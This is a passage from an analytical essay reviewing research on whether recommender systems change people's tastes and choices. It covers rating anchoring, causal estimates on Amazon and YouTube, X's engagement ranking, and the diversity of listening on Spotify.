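A dollar amount is harder to reinterpret, because a dollar buys the same things whatever rating is on the screen. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same four researchers ran three experiments in which students said how much they would pay for digital songs. In the first, the researchers showed students random star ratings, which the students believed the system had predicted from their own tastes. The ratings changed what students would pay, even after the researchers accounted for how much each student liked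 the songs. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, where Adomavicius and Curley work, each extra star raised the amount students would pay by 10 to 15%.

Students in the first experiment could choose whether to listen to samples. Someone who hasn't heard a song has a good reason to offer more if a system predicts she will love it, so the result could reflect sensible use of information. The third experiment required students to sample each song before naming a price, and the ratings still affected their offers. A sample leaves some uncertainty about the song, but this result makes it less likely that the students were only making up for not knowing the music.

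The willingness-to-pay result answers the part of the objection about stars, because the recommendations also affected how much students would pay, and a seller could profit from that. But it doesn't show that the students liked the songs more. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, which Adomavicius and colleagues cite in their slides, people wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security numbers and then bid on products. Those with higher digits bid 60 to 120% more, although the digits gave them no reason to like the products more. If people build their preferences when asked, as Slovic argued, a number they have just seen can influence their answer in either stars or dollars.

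A better test of taste would give students the songs and count how often they played them a month later, with no ratings on the screen. If the songs with inflated ratings got more plays, the ratings would have had an effect that outlasted the students' answers in the experiment. The anchoring experiments can't show this because they measured people's responses within a single session.

### How a wrong prediction gets into the data

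Anchored ratings cause a problem even if nobody's taste changes, because the service uses them to make its next predictions. Suppose Ana would give a film 3 stars unprompted, but the service shows her a wrong prediction of 4. If this pulls her rating as strongly as in the joke experiment, she gives the film 3.35. In the service's records, its prediction is then off by only 0.65 of a star instead of 1, and Ana appears to like the film more than she does.

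If the service then predicts 3.35 for Ben, whose tastes match hers, he will give the film about 3.12. The next person like them will see 3.12 and give 3.04. Here the error shrinks toward zero because each user corrects about two-thirds of it.

The distortion won't die out if the service keeps adding to it. Suppose the service earns more from this film and adds one star to every prediction for it. Ben now sees 4.35 and gives 3.47, the next user sees 4.47 and gives 3.52, and the ratings settle at about 3.54. Everyone in the chain would have given the film a 3 without seeing a prediction. The engineers would see predictions one star above the ratings, but the 4.54 on the screen would be more than a star and a half above people's unprompted opinion. In 2003, Cosley and colleagues already worried that manipulators could profit in this way.

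A prediction that is too low can last longer because fewer people watch the film and give the ratings that would correct it. If the service predicts 2 stars for a film that people would give 4, few of them will watch it.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tried the kind of correction that measures the average pull and subtracts it, and called it very problematic, most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and between items. If the prediction pulls Ana's ratings by 0.7 per star and doesn't pull Ben's at all, subtracting the average of 0.35 removes half of Ana's bias and biases Ben's ratings, which were accurate. The paper recommends preventing the bias when people give their ratings, and found that some screen designs reduced it more than others.

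Even if a service hid its prediction when users rated an item, the prediction might still influence their ratings. In the sitcom experiment, predictions shifted ratings at least as much when people saw them before watching as when they saw them afterward. To prevent this, the service would also have to hide the prediction when people choose what to watch, which is when they most want to see it.

### Replying to what you dislike

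Social media companies mostly rely on behaviour rather than ratings, because people produce far more of it. The ranking method that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 predicted ten types of engagement with each post, including replying and staying on it for at least two minutes. Behaviour avoids the problem of a star scale, but it has to be interpreted. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that someone may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her, or because she is checking whether it is true. Watch time alone doesn't reliably show which reason applies.

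A reply is even more ambiguous, but the code that Twitter (now X) released in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If a ranking used only these two signals, with that weighting, a post that a user had a 50% chance of liking and no chance of replying to would score 0.50. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply would score 0.10 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.64, and would rank higher. If she replies mainly to tell people they are wrong, the ranking will favour posts she disagrees with.

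In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The participants rated how important 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, were to them. They also installed a browser extension that collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

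The researchers compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with other rankings, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The values in posts from followed accounts correlated at 0.30 with the user's own, so people had mostly chosen to follow accounts that fit what they care about. But the values that made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed correlated at −0.15 with the user's own. Among posts from followed accounts, the algorithm on average favoured those that fit the user's values less.

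The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, at −0.23 compared with −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans.

To explain this, the researchers looked at what people did in the next 24 hours. The posts people liked matched their values reasonably well (correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans), and the posts they reposted matched better (0.41 and 0.28). The posts they replied to did not match (−0.07 and 0.06). Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values, that the algorithm treats the replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts, and that they reply to those too.

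The evidence for the mismatch is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The behavioural data are 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 participants, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The study was not randomised, and the researchers say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their data also suggest another explanation. Posts that were popular across the whole platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so an algorithm that favoured popular posts would produce a similar gap between the parties without learning anything from Democrats' angry replies.

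People may want to see posts that express values they don't share. Someone who cares little about tradition, for example, may still want to know what traditionalists are saying. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users more directly what they wanted to see. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, together with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, but users in this study wanted the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the recent tweets overall, and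 they did not prefer its political choices.

### Which answer to believe

Like clicks, what people say they want is an imperfect measure of their real preferences. People answering a survey may describe the reader they would like to be, and the anchoring experiments show how easily a number on the screen can change a considered answer.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared articles chosen to match what people actually wanted to read with articles chosen to match what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to click on the first kind and enjoyed them more. However, they felt their time was better spent with the second kind, and were more willing to pay for a service that recommended those and to use it again. A service that relies only on clicks would therefore miss the value people placed on the second kind.

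People also say what they want when given the chance. In two experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), with 141 and 250 participants, users set how much weight their feeds should give to various values. The resulting feeds were closer to their own values and very different from their engagement-based feeds. In October 2026 Meta began letting Facebook users describe their interests in their own words, but Trattner notes that it combines these requests with the existing signals. A user who asks for fewer disaster videos but watches one to the end therefore gives the system conflicting signals.

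This evidence supports the measurement-limits view most strongly. If a prediction shown after a programme has ended can move the viewer's rating by half a star, then a changed rating is poor evidence of changed taste, at least when people can see the prediction as they rate. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting ratings without showing the prediction, as Cosley and colleagues did for comparison.

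The song prices are the best evidence among these results for the cumulative influence view, because they show that a recommendation can change a decision that costs money. The padded film ratings also show how a small pull can persist across many users. But it persists in the service's records, so a feed could represent someone less and less accurately without changing her tastes.

The 0.30 correlation for followed accounts and the likes and reposts support the minimal effects view, since they suggest that people largely choose what fits them. The view's claim that recommenders mostly reflect existing preferences is harder to defend, because X's feed partly reflected what provoked its users. If a user's log shows her replying to more and more posts about immigration, a researcher can't tell from it whether her interest has grown or she is losing her temper more often.

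## Whether the algorithm or the user is responsible

A log records what someone did while a recommender was running, but not what they would have done without it, and a researcher needs to know both to find out what the recommender changed. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, notices a recommended winter hat and clicks on it. People who want gloves often want other warm clothes, so she might have searched for a hat without the recommendation.

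Suppose 100 shoppers click on a recommended hat, and 75 of them would otherwise have found it through search. The recommender caused only 25 of the visits to the hat's page, but anyone counting clicks would credit it with all 100. Sharma and colleagues call the other 75 *convenience clicks*, because the recommendation only saved those shoppers some effort. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" list is especially likely to attract such clicks, because it finds products that the same people want.

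Self-selection causes the same difficulty with political videos. If a man's viewing moves toward the far right, YouTube's recommendations may have led him there, or he may have sought out such videos himself. His viewing history also leaves out the videos that YouTube recommended and he ignored, so it doesn't show whether the recommendations were more or less extreme than the videos he chose.

### When the log trains the recommender

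Companies use these logs to build the next version of the recommender, and researchers use them to judge which recommenders work best. But the logs mix a user's tastes with the system's influence, because her tastes affect both what the system recommends, through her past choices, and what she picks now. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem *algorithmic confounding* in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

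To compare recommenders, engineers commonly hide some of users' recorded choices and check which program predicts them best. Suppose a film site has mostly shown its users comedies, so they have mostly watched comedies. A program like the old one will predict the hidden choices well. Another program might recommend documentaries that those users would have enjoyed more, but it will score badly because few of them knew the documentaries existed. Chaney and colleagues point to MovieLens, whose public data researchers use heavily. The site recommends films by comparing users' past behaviour, so programs that work the same way probably do better on its data than they would elsewhere.

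Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users to see what happens when a recommender keeps learning from choices it influenced. Each item had a fixed value for each user. At each step, a user picked one item based on how much she expected to like it and how high it was in the list. With their settings, she would pick the tenth item over the first only if she expected to like it about six times as much.

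A recommender trained once made users' choices slightly more alike than an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true values would have, and the effect soon faded. Retraining it at every step made choices more alike than the ideal would have, with no matching gain in how much people liked what they got. Users who got less value from the system generally had choices closer to those of the user most like them.

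Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed in these simulations, so users' choices converged without any change in taste. If listeners' choices converge in the logs of a real music service, their tastes may or may not have converged too. We can't tell from the simulations how large the effect is on any real service, because that depends on how strongly people favour the top of a list and how much they find elsewhere.

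Chaney and colleagues recommend that companies record what their systems showed as well as what users chose. Analysts can then give more weight to choices that the system made unlikely. If the film site showed a comedy to half its users and a documentary to one in 50, each viewing of the documentary would count 25 times as much as a viewing of the comedy. In a preliminary test, weighting made the simulated users better off and their choices less alike. But it can't help with a film that the site never showed, because there are no viewings to weight.

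### Sudden crowds on Amazon

Outside researchers usually can't turn off a company's recommendations for a random half of its customers. Sharma and colleagues instead looked for events that caused sudden surges in traffic to a single Amazon page, using browsing records that 2.1 million people had agreed to share through a Microsoft toolbar. They kept days when a product drew at least five times its usual traffic.

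Such a crowd doesn't by itself show that the recommendations caused the clicks. After the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television in 2013, many people visited its Amazon page, and some clicked on his older books, which were recommended there. But the show may also have made people curious about all his books. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the cases in which the number of people reaching the recommended products directly, for instance by searching, stayed roughly steady, which left about 4,300 sudden crowds.

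Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations. A crowd brings 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks, while interest in the recommended products is otherwise steady. The recommendations therefore cause those 30 clicks, or 3 for every 100 extra visits. At that rate, they cause 3 of the usual 12 clicks. The other 9 are convenience clicks, from people who would have reached those products anyway. These figures are invented to match the actual estimates, a causal click rate of about 3% and a causal share of about 25%.

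Sharma and colleagues think the true share is lower still, because people would search harder if Amazon removed every recommendation. However, they assume that the crowd responds to recommendations as ordinary visitors do. Someone who came for one ebook might ignore everything else on the page, which would make the estimate too low. The crowds did contain more people with narrow interests than usual, and ebooks were over-represented. Requiring steady demand also favours recommended products that few people look for, which lowers the estimate further. The true share could therefore be above 25%.

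Outside evidence gives the figure some support. About 30% of visits to Amazon's product pages came from recommendations of all kinds, and a quarter of that is roughly 8% of visits. In a separate randomized experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, giving users recommendations raised page views by 5 to 9% compared with withholding them.

The share depends a lot on what people could have found on their own. In the MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations accounted for 60% of the viewing of films that the site could recommend. This isn't directly comparable to the Amazon figure, which counts only clicks on recommendations. But it makes sense that a shopper who wants a hat will search for one, while few people search for a film they have never heard of.

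### Copies of a real viewer on YouTube

Most of the argument about YouTube concerns extremism. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called its recommender potentially one of the century's most powerful radicalising instruments, and argued that it keeps offering people something stronger than what they just watched. Researchers tested this claim with automated accounts that watch videos and click on recommendations according to a rule. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). The average score rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts as they followed recommendations, and fell only from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing ones.

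These audits measure what YouTube offers a passive viewer, but they don't show what a real person would have watched on their own. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 viewing histories of real Americans from a panel that recorded desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 included substantial far-right viewing.

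For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage. If the recommender pushes people toward extremes, the accounts that follow it should end up with more partisan videos than the account that copies the person.

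The accounts that followed the recommender ended up with less partisan videos than the real users did. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right video in the person's history. For the account that took the top sidebar video, each extra far-right video among the person's first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so 20 more would widen it by about 0.06, or three-quarters of the standard deviation of the videos' scores. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender, if anything, moderates what people watch.

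Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession. These people went on to watch more partisan videos than the automated accounts with the same history did. The researchers infer that such a burst is a sign that the person's interests have changed, since the recommender then offered less partisan video than the person went on to choose.

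Brown (2024) reported the study in the American magazine *Reason* under the headline *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*. The headline is true of the automated accounts, which clicked on whatever the rule chose. The real far-right viewers were also shown recommendations, but these hadn't steered them away.

The study also doesn't measure what the person would have watched without recommendations. Suppose a man's videos average 0.20 on the partisan scale, and the account that follows the sidebar averages 0.10. The study attributes the 0.10 difference to the man's own preference. But without recommendations he might never have found his favourite channels, and might have averaged 0.05. In that case the recommendations raised his average by 0.15, because each list included something extreme and he always picked it. The study is good evidence against the idea that YouTube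 leads passive viewers to extreme videos, but much weaker evidence about people who pick selectively from what it offers.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly recommendations adjust when a person's viewing changes. Accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist's history. Far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. This suggests that someone who loses interest in far-right videos can get away from them fairly easily, at least if their viewing changes as abruptly as the accounts' did.

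All these findings describe YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce what it called borderline content, and no one can rerun the earlier version. The data also exclude phones, and the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

### What people saw and what they clicked

A browser extension can record both the recommendations on a person's screen and what she does with them. Researchers prefer such records to asking people because, as *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* notes, people tend to overstate how much news they read.

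*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, for a median of 133 days. It used experts' lists to identify 290 extremist channels, such as those of white nationalists, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative category is broad enough to include Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for 22% of the time people spent on alternative channels.

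A small group of people, who tended to have expressed high resentment toward women or Black people in an earlier survey, did most of the viewing. Many of them subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3% of people who didn't already subscribe to one of these channels watched a video from one because YouTube recommended it.

A rate of 3% is low for one person, but 3% of 200 million people would be 6 million, though most of them may have watched only one video. Chen and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on how often recommendations lead people to these channels. They also point out that the people most open to this material may have found it before 2019. A person who subscribed in 2018 after a recommendation would appear in their data as someone who already wanted the channel.

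Google Search users also differed by party more in the news they visited than in the results they saw. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) compared the news sources in people's search results with the ones they visited, in 2018 and 2020. The results shown to Democrats and Republicans differed only a little, partly because they had typed different queries. On a scale where negative scores mean left-leaning news, strong Democrats' overall news visits scored 0.10 lower than independents' in 2018 and 0.03 lower in 2020. Strong Republicans' visits scored 0.10 higher in 2018 and 0.08 higher in 2020.

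This is good evidence that Google wasn't showing each party a separate version of the news. It is weaker evidence that Google's ranking had no influence, because the study compares users with one another, and a ranking that shifted everyone equally would not change the difference between Democrats and Republicans. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) concludes that a result's rank mattered more to people's choice of news than whether they knew the source. It also found that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than otherwise. People may prefer sources they agree with and still click on many of the top results.

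### Recommendations assigned at random

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, avoided self-selection by building their own site. It looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations, but the researchers controlled which recommendations each person got. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total.

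In three of the experiments, participants first answered a survey. A week later they watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. Researchers randomly assigned each participant either a slanted recommender, which offered three videos on the same side as the last one watched and one on the other side, or a balanced recommender, which offered two from each side. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning people to a sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed constant.

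The slanted recommender changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed. It had no substantial effect on their views about the policy, their hostility toward the other party or their trust in the media. The starting video, also assigned at random, did affect the views of moderates, so the surveys were able to detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges got people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

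The two recommenders were not very different, however. Someone clicking at random would pick a video on the same side as the previous one about three times out of four with the slanted recommender and two times out of four with the balanced one. That is a difference of one video per session, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. With an average of about 2,200 people per experiment, the surveys could also have missed an effect as small as 0.1 SD. The findings are strong evidence against large, immediate effects on most people, but Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible minority.

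### A campaign that retrained the recommender

Changing someone's recommendations in an experiment may also change the recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. It raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until each had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

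Users assigned to the campaign spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and 2.18% more time overall. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, although the platform had stopped promoting the clips.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. Before the campaign, the platform rarely showed celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had no way to discover this. The promoted clips gave it new evidence about these users, and their feeds then included a larger share of games, anime and sports videos, which people who liked celebrity content had already tended to get. Live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, gained no viewing time. If the clips had simply made people fonder of the app, live viewing should probably have risen too.

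The experiment provides much stronger evidence for the increase in use than for this explanation. A recommender responds to its users, so the feed would also be expected to change if the users changed first. In almost every category, users became more likely to watch what the platform recommended, which could mean that the recommendations improved or that users became more willing to watch. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully exclude the second possibility. The feed's mix might also have changed because people were watching more at 3 a.m., if tastes differ at that hour. After the campaign, the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% relative to its earlier level, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the system had been undersupplying celebrity videos.

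The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18% of the chosen users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, so nearly all the increase must have come from about one user in six. Their late-night use rose by an estimated 93% during the campaign, after a single clip of under 30 seconds. An adapting recommender could help explain that, but the result needs replication.

If Luo and colleagues are right, a change in behaviour can last for weeks with no lasting change in the person, because the service keeps acting on its records of that behaviour. Two users with identical tastes could go on watching different things because only one received a celebrity clip in May. A follow-up that counts viewing time would show a lasting effect, but only a test outside the feed could show whether tastes had changed. The recommender also learns from all users, so the campaign may have slightly altered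 the comparison group's feeds, which would make the measured effect too small.

### How both can be responsible

Responsibility doesn't have to add up to 100%, though people often talk as if a larger share for the user left a smaller one for the algorithm. Suppose 100 people watch a conspiracy video that they would never have found without a recommendation, and would not have clicked on unless they were already suspicious of the government. All 100 views depend on both the recommendation and the users' suspicion. Similarly, the purchases by the 25 hat buyers whom Amazon's list influenced also depended on those buyers wanting a hat.

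Responsibility becomes even harder to divide over time, because a user's current tastes may come partly from earlier recommendations. Suppose twin sisters with the same interests open accounts on the same day. By chance, one gets several political videos in her first week and watches two. The service shows her more, she watches some of those, and by June politics makes up 30% of her viewing, compared with 5% of her sister's. She chose each video she watched, but the difference between the sisters came from what the service happened to show in the first week.

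A researcher who began studying the twins in June would find that the first twin chose far more politics than an automated account clicking at random, and would attribute the difference to her preferences. That would be a fair description of her in June, but it would not explain where those preferences came from. The YouTube studies by Hosseinmardi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both have this limitation, because they begin with people who had already used the site for years.

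To find out whether recommendations change what people choose, a researcher would have to randomise them from the day people join, wait several months, and then offer everyone the same list. If twins who had received different recommendations chose alike from that list, the service had only been showing them different things. If the twin who had been shown more politics still chose more of it, the recommendations had changed what she would pick, although she might only have learned about political channels she would always have liked.

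## Whether recommenders narrow what people listen to and watch

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser warned that personalised services would give each user a smaller and more familiar selection of what is available. Other writers have expected recommenders to send everybody to the same few hits. Both could be right, because Pariser was concerned with the variety in one person's choices, and the others with the variety across all users' choices.

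Suppose Rosa plays ten folk songs in January and Karl plays ten metal songs. In February a recommender suggests the same 12 songs to both, half folk and half metal, and they each play all 12 and nothing else. Each of them now hears more songs, and in two genres instead of one, so their *individual diversity*, the range within one person's choices, has risen. But their *aggregate diversity*, the range across everyone's choices, has fallen, because together they played 20 different songs in January and only 12 in February.

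A recommender can also reduce the variety each person hears while increasing the variety across people. Suppose Rosa and Karl both start with the same ten radio hits, and the recommender then leads her to eight folk songs and him to eight metal songs instead. Each hears fewer songs, but together they play 16 instead of 10, with none in common.

Research on shopping has tended to find that recommenders widen the range of things each customer buys while making customers' purchases more alike. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) found that recommenders can make sales less diverse overall. One likely reason is that a recommender trained on purchases has the most data on products that already sell well, so the new things it introduces to customers are often the same for many of them. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) tested the effect on sales in a randomised field experiment.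 According to *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), they found that introducing recommendations left each customer's range the same or somewhat wider and made sales less diverse overall.

Studies of other services don't all agree. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) review some experiments where recommendations widened people's choices and others where they narrowed them. They think it is still unclear whether the services really differ or whether researchers measure diversity differently.

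### Three measures of one person's range

The simplest measure of a listener's range is the number of different songs she plays. A measure of concentration also accounts for how evenly she spreads her plays. The Herfindahl index, for example, is the sum of the squares of each song's share of her plays. It is 1 if she plays a single song and close to 0 if she spreads her plays evenly among very many.

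Neither measure accounts for how similar the songs are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, point out that someone who splits her time between two Beatles songs gets the same score as someone who splits it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They used 850 million playlists, mostly made by users, to place every song in a mathematical space where songs that often share a playlist lie close together. Their score for a listener is the average similarity between the songs she plays and the centre of all her listening. A score of 1 means her songs are practically identical, and lower scores mean a wider range.

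The three measures can give conflicting results for the same person. The table shows a listener who plays 100 songs a month, assuming songs from unrelated genres have a similarity of 0 and any two Beatles songs have a similarity of 0.9.

| Month | What she plays | Different songs | Concentration | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A funk song and a Gregorian chant, 50 times each | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
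| February | Ten Beatles songs, 10 times each | 10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| March | One song 91 times, and nine songs from nine other genres once each | 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Between January and February, the listener went from two songs to ten and spread her plays more evenly, but the songs became much more alike. Between February and March, the number of songs stayed the same, her plays became eight times as concentrated, and the songs became slightly less alike. Depending on the measure, a researcher could truthfully report that her range widened, narrowed or didn't change.

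Spotify users with high similarity scores, meaning a narrow range, tended to spread their plays less evenly across genres. Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between the score and a measure of that evenness. But that correlation compares different people. A recommender that keeps suggesting more songs by the artists someone already plays could raise both the number of songs they play and their similarity score.

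### What Spotify picks and what listeners pick

Anderson and colleagues applied their score to Spotify's records from July 2019, which cover over 100 million users and about 70 billion plays. They focused on paying subscribers, who can play whatever they like. They split each subscriber's listening into songs the subscriber chose, by searching, opening their own collection or playing another user's playlist, and songs Spotify chose, through personalised playlists, editors' playlists and radio stations generated from one song. For the vast majority of subscribers, the songs Spotify chose were more alike than the songs they chose themselves.

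People's recommended listening on Spotify could be less varied than the listening they choose themselves even if Spotify hasn't narrowed what they listen to. Anderson and colleagues say that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. A radio station built from one song is supposed to sound like that song. The score for how similar a person's songs are also tends to be higher when it is based on few plays, since a person who plays only one song scores exactly 1. Someone who rarely uses Spotify's playlists could therefore look narrow there just because of how the score is calculated.

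They also compared people's listening in July 2018 with their listening a year later. Those whose range had widened, relative to equally active users, were playing more from their own collections and less from Spotify's playlists. Using the playlists less may have widened their range, or they may have become curious about more kinds of music and so started searching.

Range was fairly stable for most people. Scores from consecutive months correlated at 0.72, and scores a year apart at 0.56. Anderson and colleagues describe a person's range as an inherent trait, which goes a little far, because everyone in the data used the same service throughout, and the service may have helped keep their range steady. Taste can also change while range stays the same, since someone who swapped jazz for metal could have the same score in both years.

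Anderson and colleagues ran one randomised experiment, on 540,000 users of Spotify's free version, but it measured how much people played, not how varied their listening was. For a week, they changed the order of songs in decade-themed playlists. Putting songs similar to the user's past listening first, instead of the most popular songs, raised the number of songs played by 26% among people with a narrow range and 10% among people with a wide one. So a service trying to increase plays in the short term gains most by recommending similar songs to people whose listening is already narrow. *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms* (Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) compared recommendation models and found a similar trade-off, in which the models tuned for user satisfaction improved it but reduced diversity.

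Over a year, Spotify may have an interest in wider listening. Among its least active subscribers, those with a narrow range left at a rate 30 percentage points above the average, compared with 5 points for those with a wide range. Anderson and colleagues caution that wide listening may not be the reason people stay, since keen music fans probably both listen widely and keep their subscriptions.

### Podcasts for people who had never tried one

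Randomly assigning recommendations avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to use them. Holtz and colleagues analysed an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, they saw a row labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of their home screen. For about half of them, the row held ten podcasts that a model had picked using their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of their gender, age group and country.

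The personalised row increased podcast plays by 28.9%, from only about 0.08 plays per person. Almost all of the increase came from people trying a podcast who otherwise wouldn't have. Holtz and colleagues measured the range of each person's listening with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all of a person's plays fall into one of Spotify's 13 podcast categories and rises as they spread over more. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with the personalised row, meaning their listening was narrower. Differences between listeners were 6% larger. Both results are the opposite of the pattern in shops.

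The result for individuals reverses if the average includes everyone in the experiment. The personalised row then raised entropy by 21%, because it left fewer people who never played a podcast, and those people score 0. Holtz and colleagues prefer the comparison among listeners, but it is no longer properly randomised, because the personalised row drew in people who would not otherwise have listened. They therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either row, and found that these people's listening narrowed too. This estimate assumes that age, gender and time on Spotify capture the relevant differences between those people and everyone else, which is a strong assumption.

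The word "narrower" may also overstate the change. People who listened only because of the personalised row played about 1.5 podcasts each in two weeks. With so few plays, entropy depends heavily on how the makers labelled their shows. A single play of a podcast labelled only "Comedy" scores 0, while a play of one labelled "Comedy" and "Stories" scores 0.69. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the drop came from listeners playing podcasts with fewer labels.

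Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with Lee and Hosanagar's retail experiment to differences in algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. But the choice of measure probably doesn't explain why aggregate diversity moved in opposite directions. In an appendix, they calculate the Gini coefficient, which researchers often use to measure how concentrated sales are. It is 0 when every product sells equally and approaches 1 when one product takes all the sales. Among the top 1,000 podcasts, it fell from 0.692 to 0.642 with the personalised row, so plays became less concentrated by this measure too.

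A likelier explanation is that the experiments used different comparisons. Lee and Hosanagar compared having recommendations with having none. In the podcast experiment, the control group already had recommendations, with the same ten shows for everyone of the same age, gender and country. Almost any personalised list would spread listeners across more shows than that. The experiment shows the effect of replacing a popularity chart with personal picks, and adding recommendations to a service that had none might have quite a different effect.

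### Moving from buying music to streaming it

*Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018), which has the longest record of individual listening among these studies, found that people's range widened. It used data from a service that logs what people play on more than 100 devices and programs, including iTunes and Spotify. It paired each of 448 people who started using Spotify in 2014 or 2015 with a similar person who didn't, based on how much music they had played, how varied it was and how much of it was new to them. It then compared how the two groups' listening changed.

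From about six months after joining, the new Spotify users were playing 49% more music in total than they would have otherwise. They also played more artists, songs and genres, and spread their plays more evenly among them. These effects were largest in the first weeks and then shrank, but were still substantial after half a year. People whose listening had been least varied beforehand typically changed the most.

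The matching can't rule out that people join Spotify just when they are getting more interested in music. Datta and colleagues found that the two groups' listening had moved in parallel before anyone joined. But a sudden burst of interest, for example after making a friend with a large record collection, wouldn't necessarily appear in the earlier data.

Even if Spotify caused the whole change, its recommender may have had little to do with it. Someone who buys music pays for each extra song, while a Spotify user can try one at no extra charge. Both groups also belonged to a logging service that people join to get music recommendations, so people who didn't use Spotify could get recommendations too. And Spotify introduced Discover Weekly, its personalised playlist of songs the user hasn't heard, less than two weeks before the data end. The result is therefore better evidence that free access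 broadens listening than it is that algorithms do.

### Taste, information or convenience

Any of these changes in listening could reflect a new taste, better information about what suits an existing one, or the convenience of playing whatever is most readily available.

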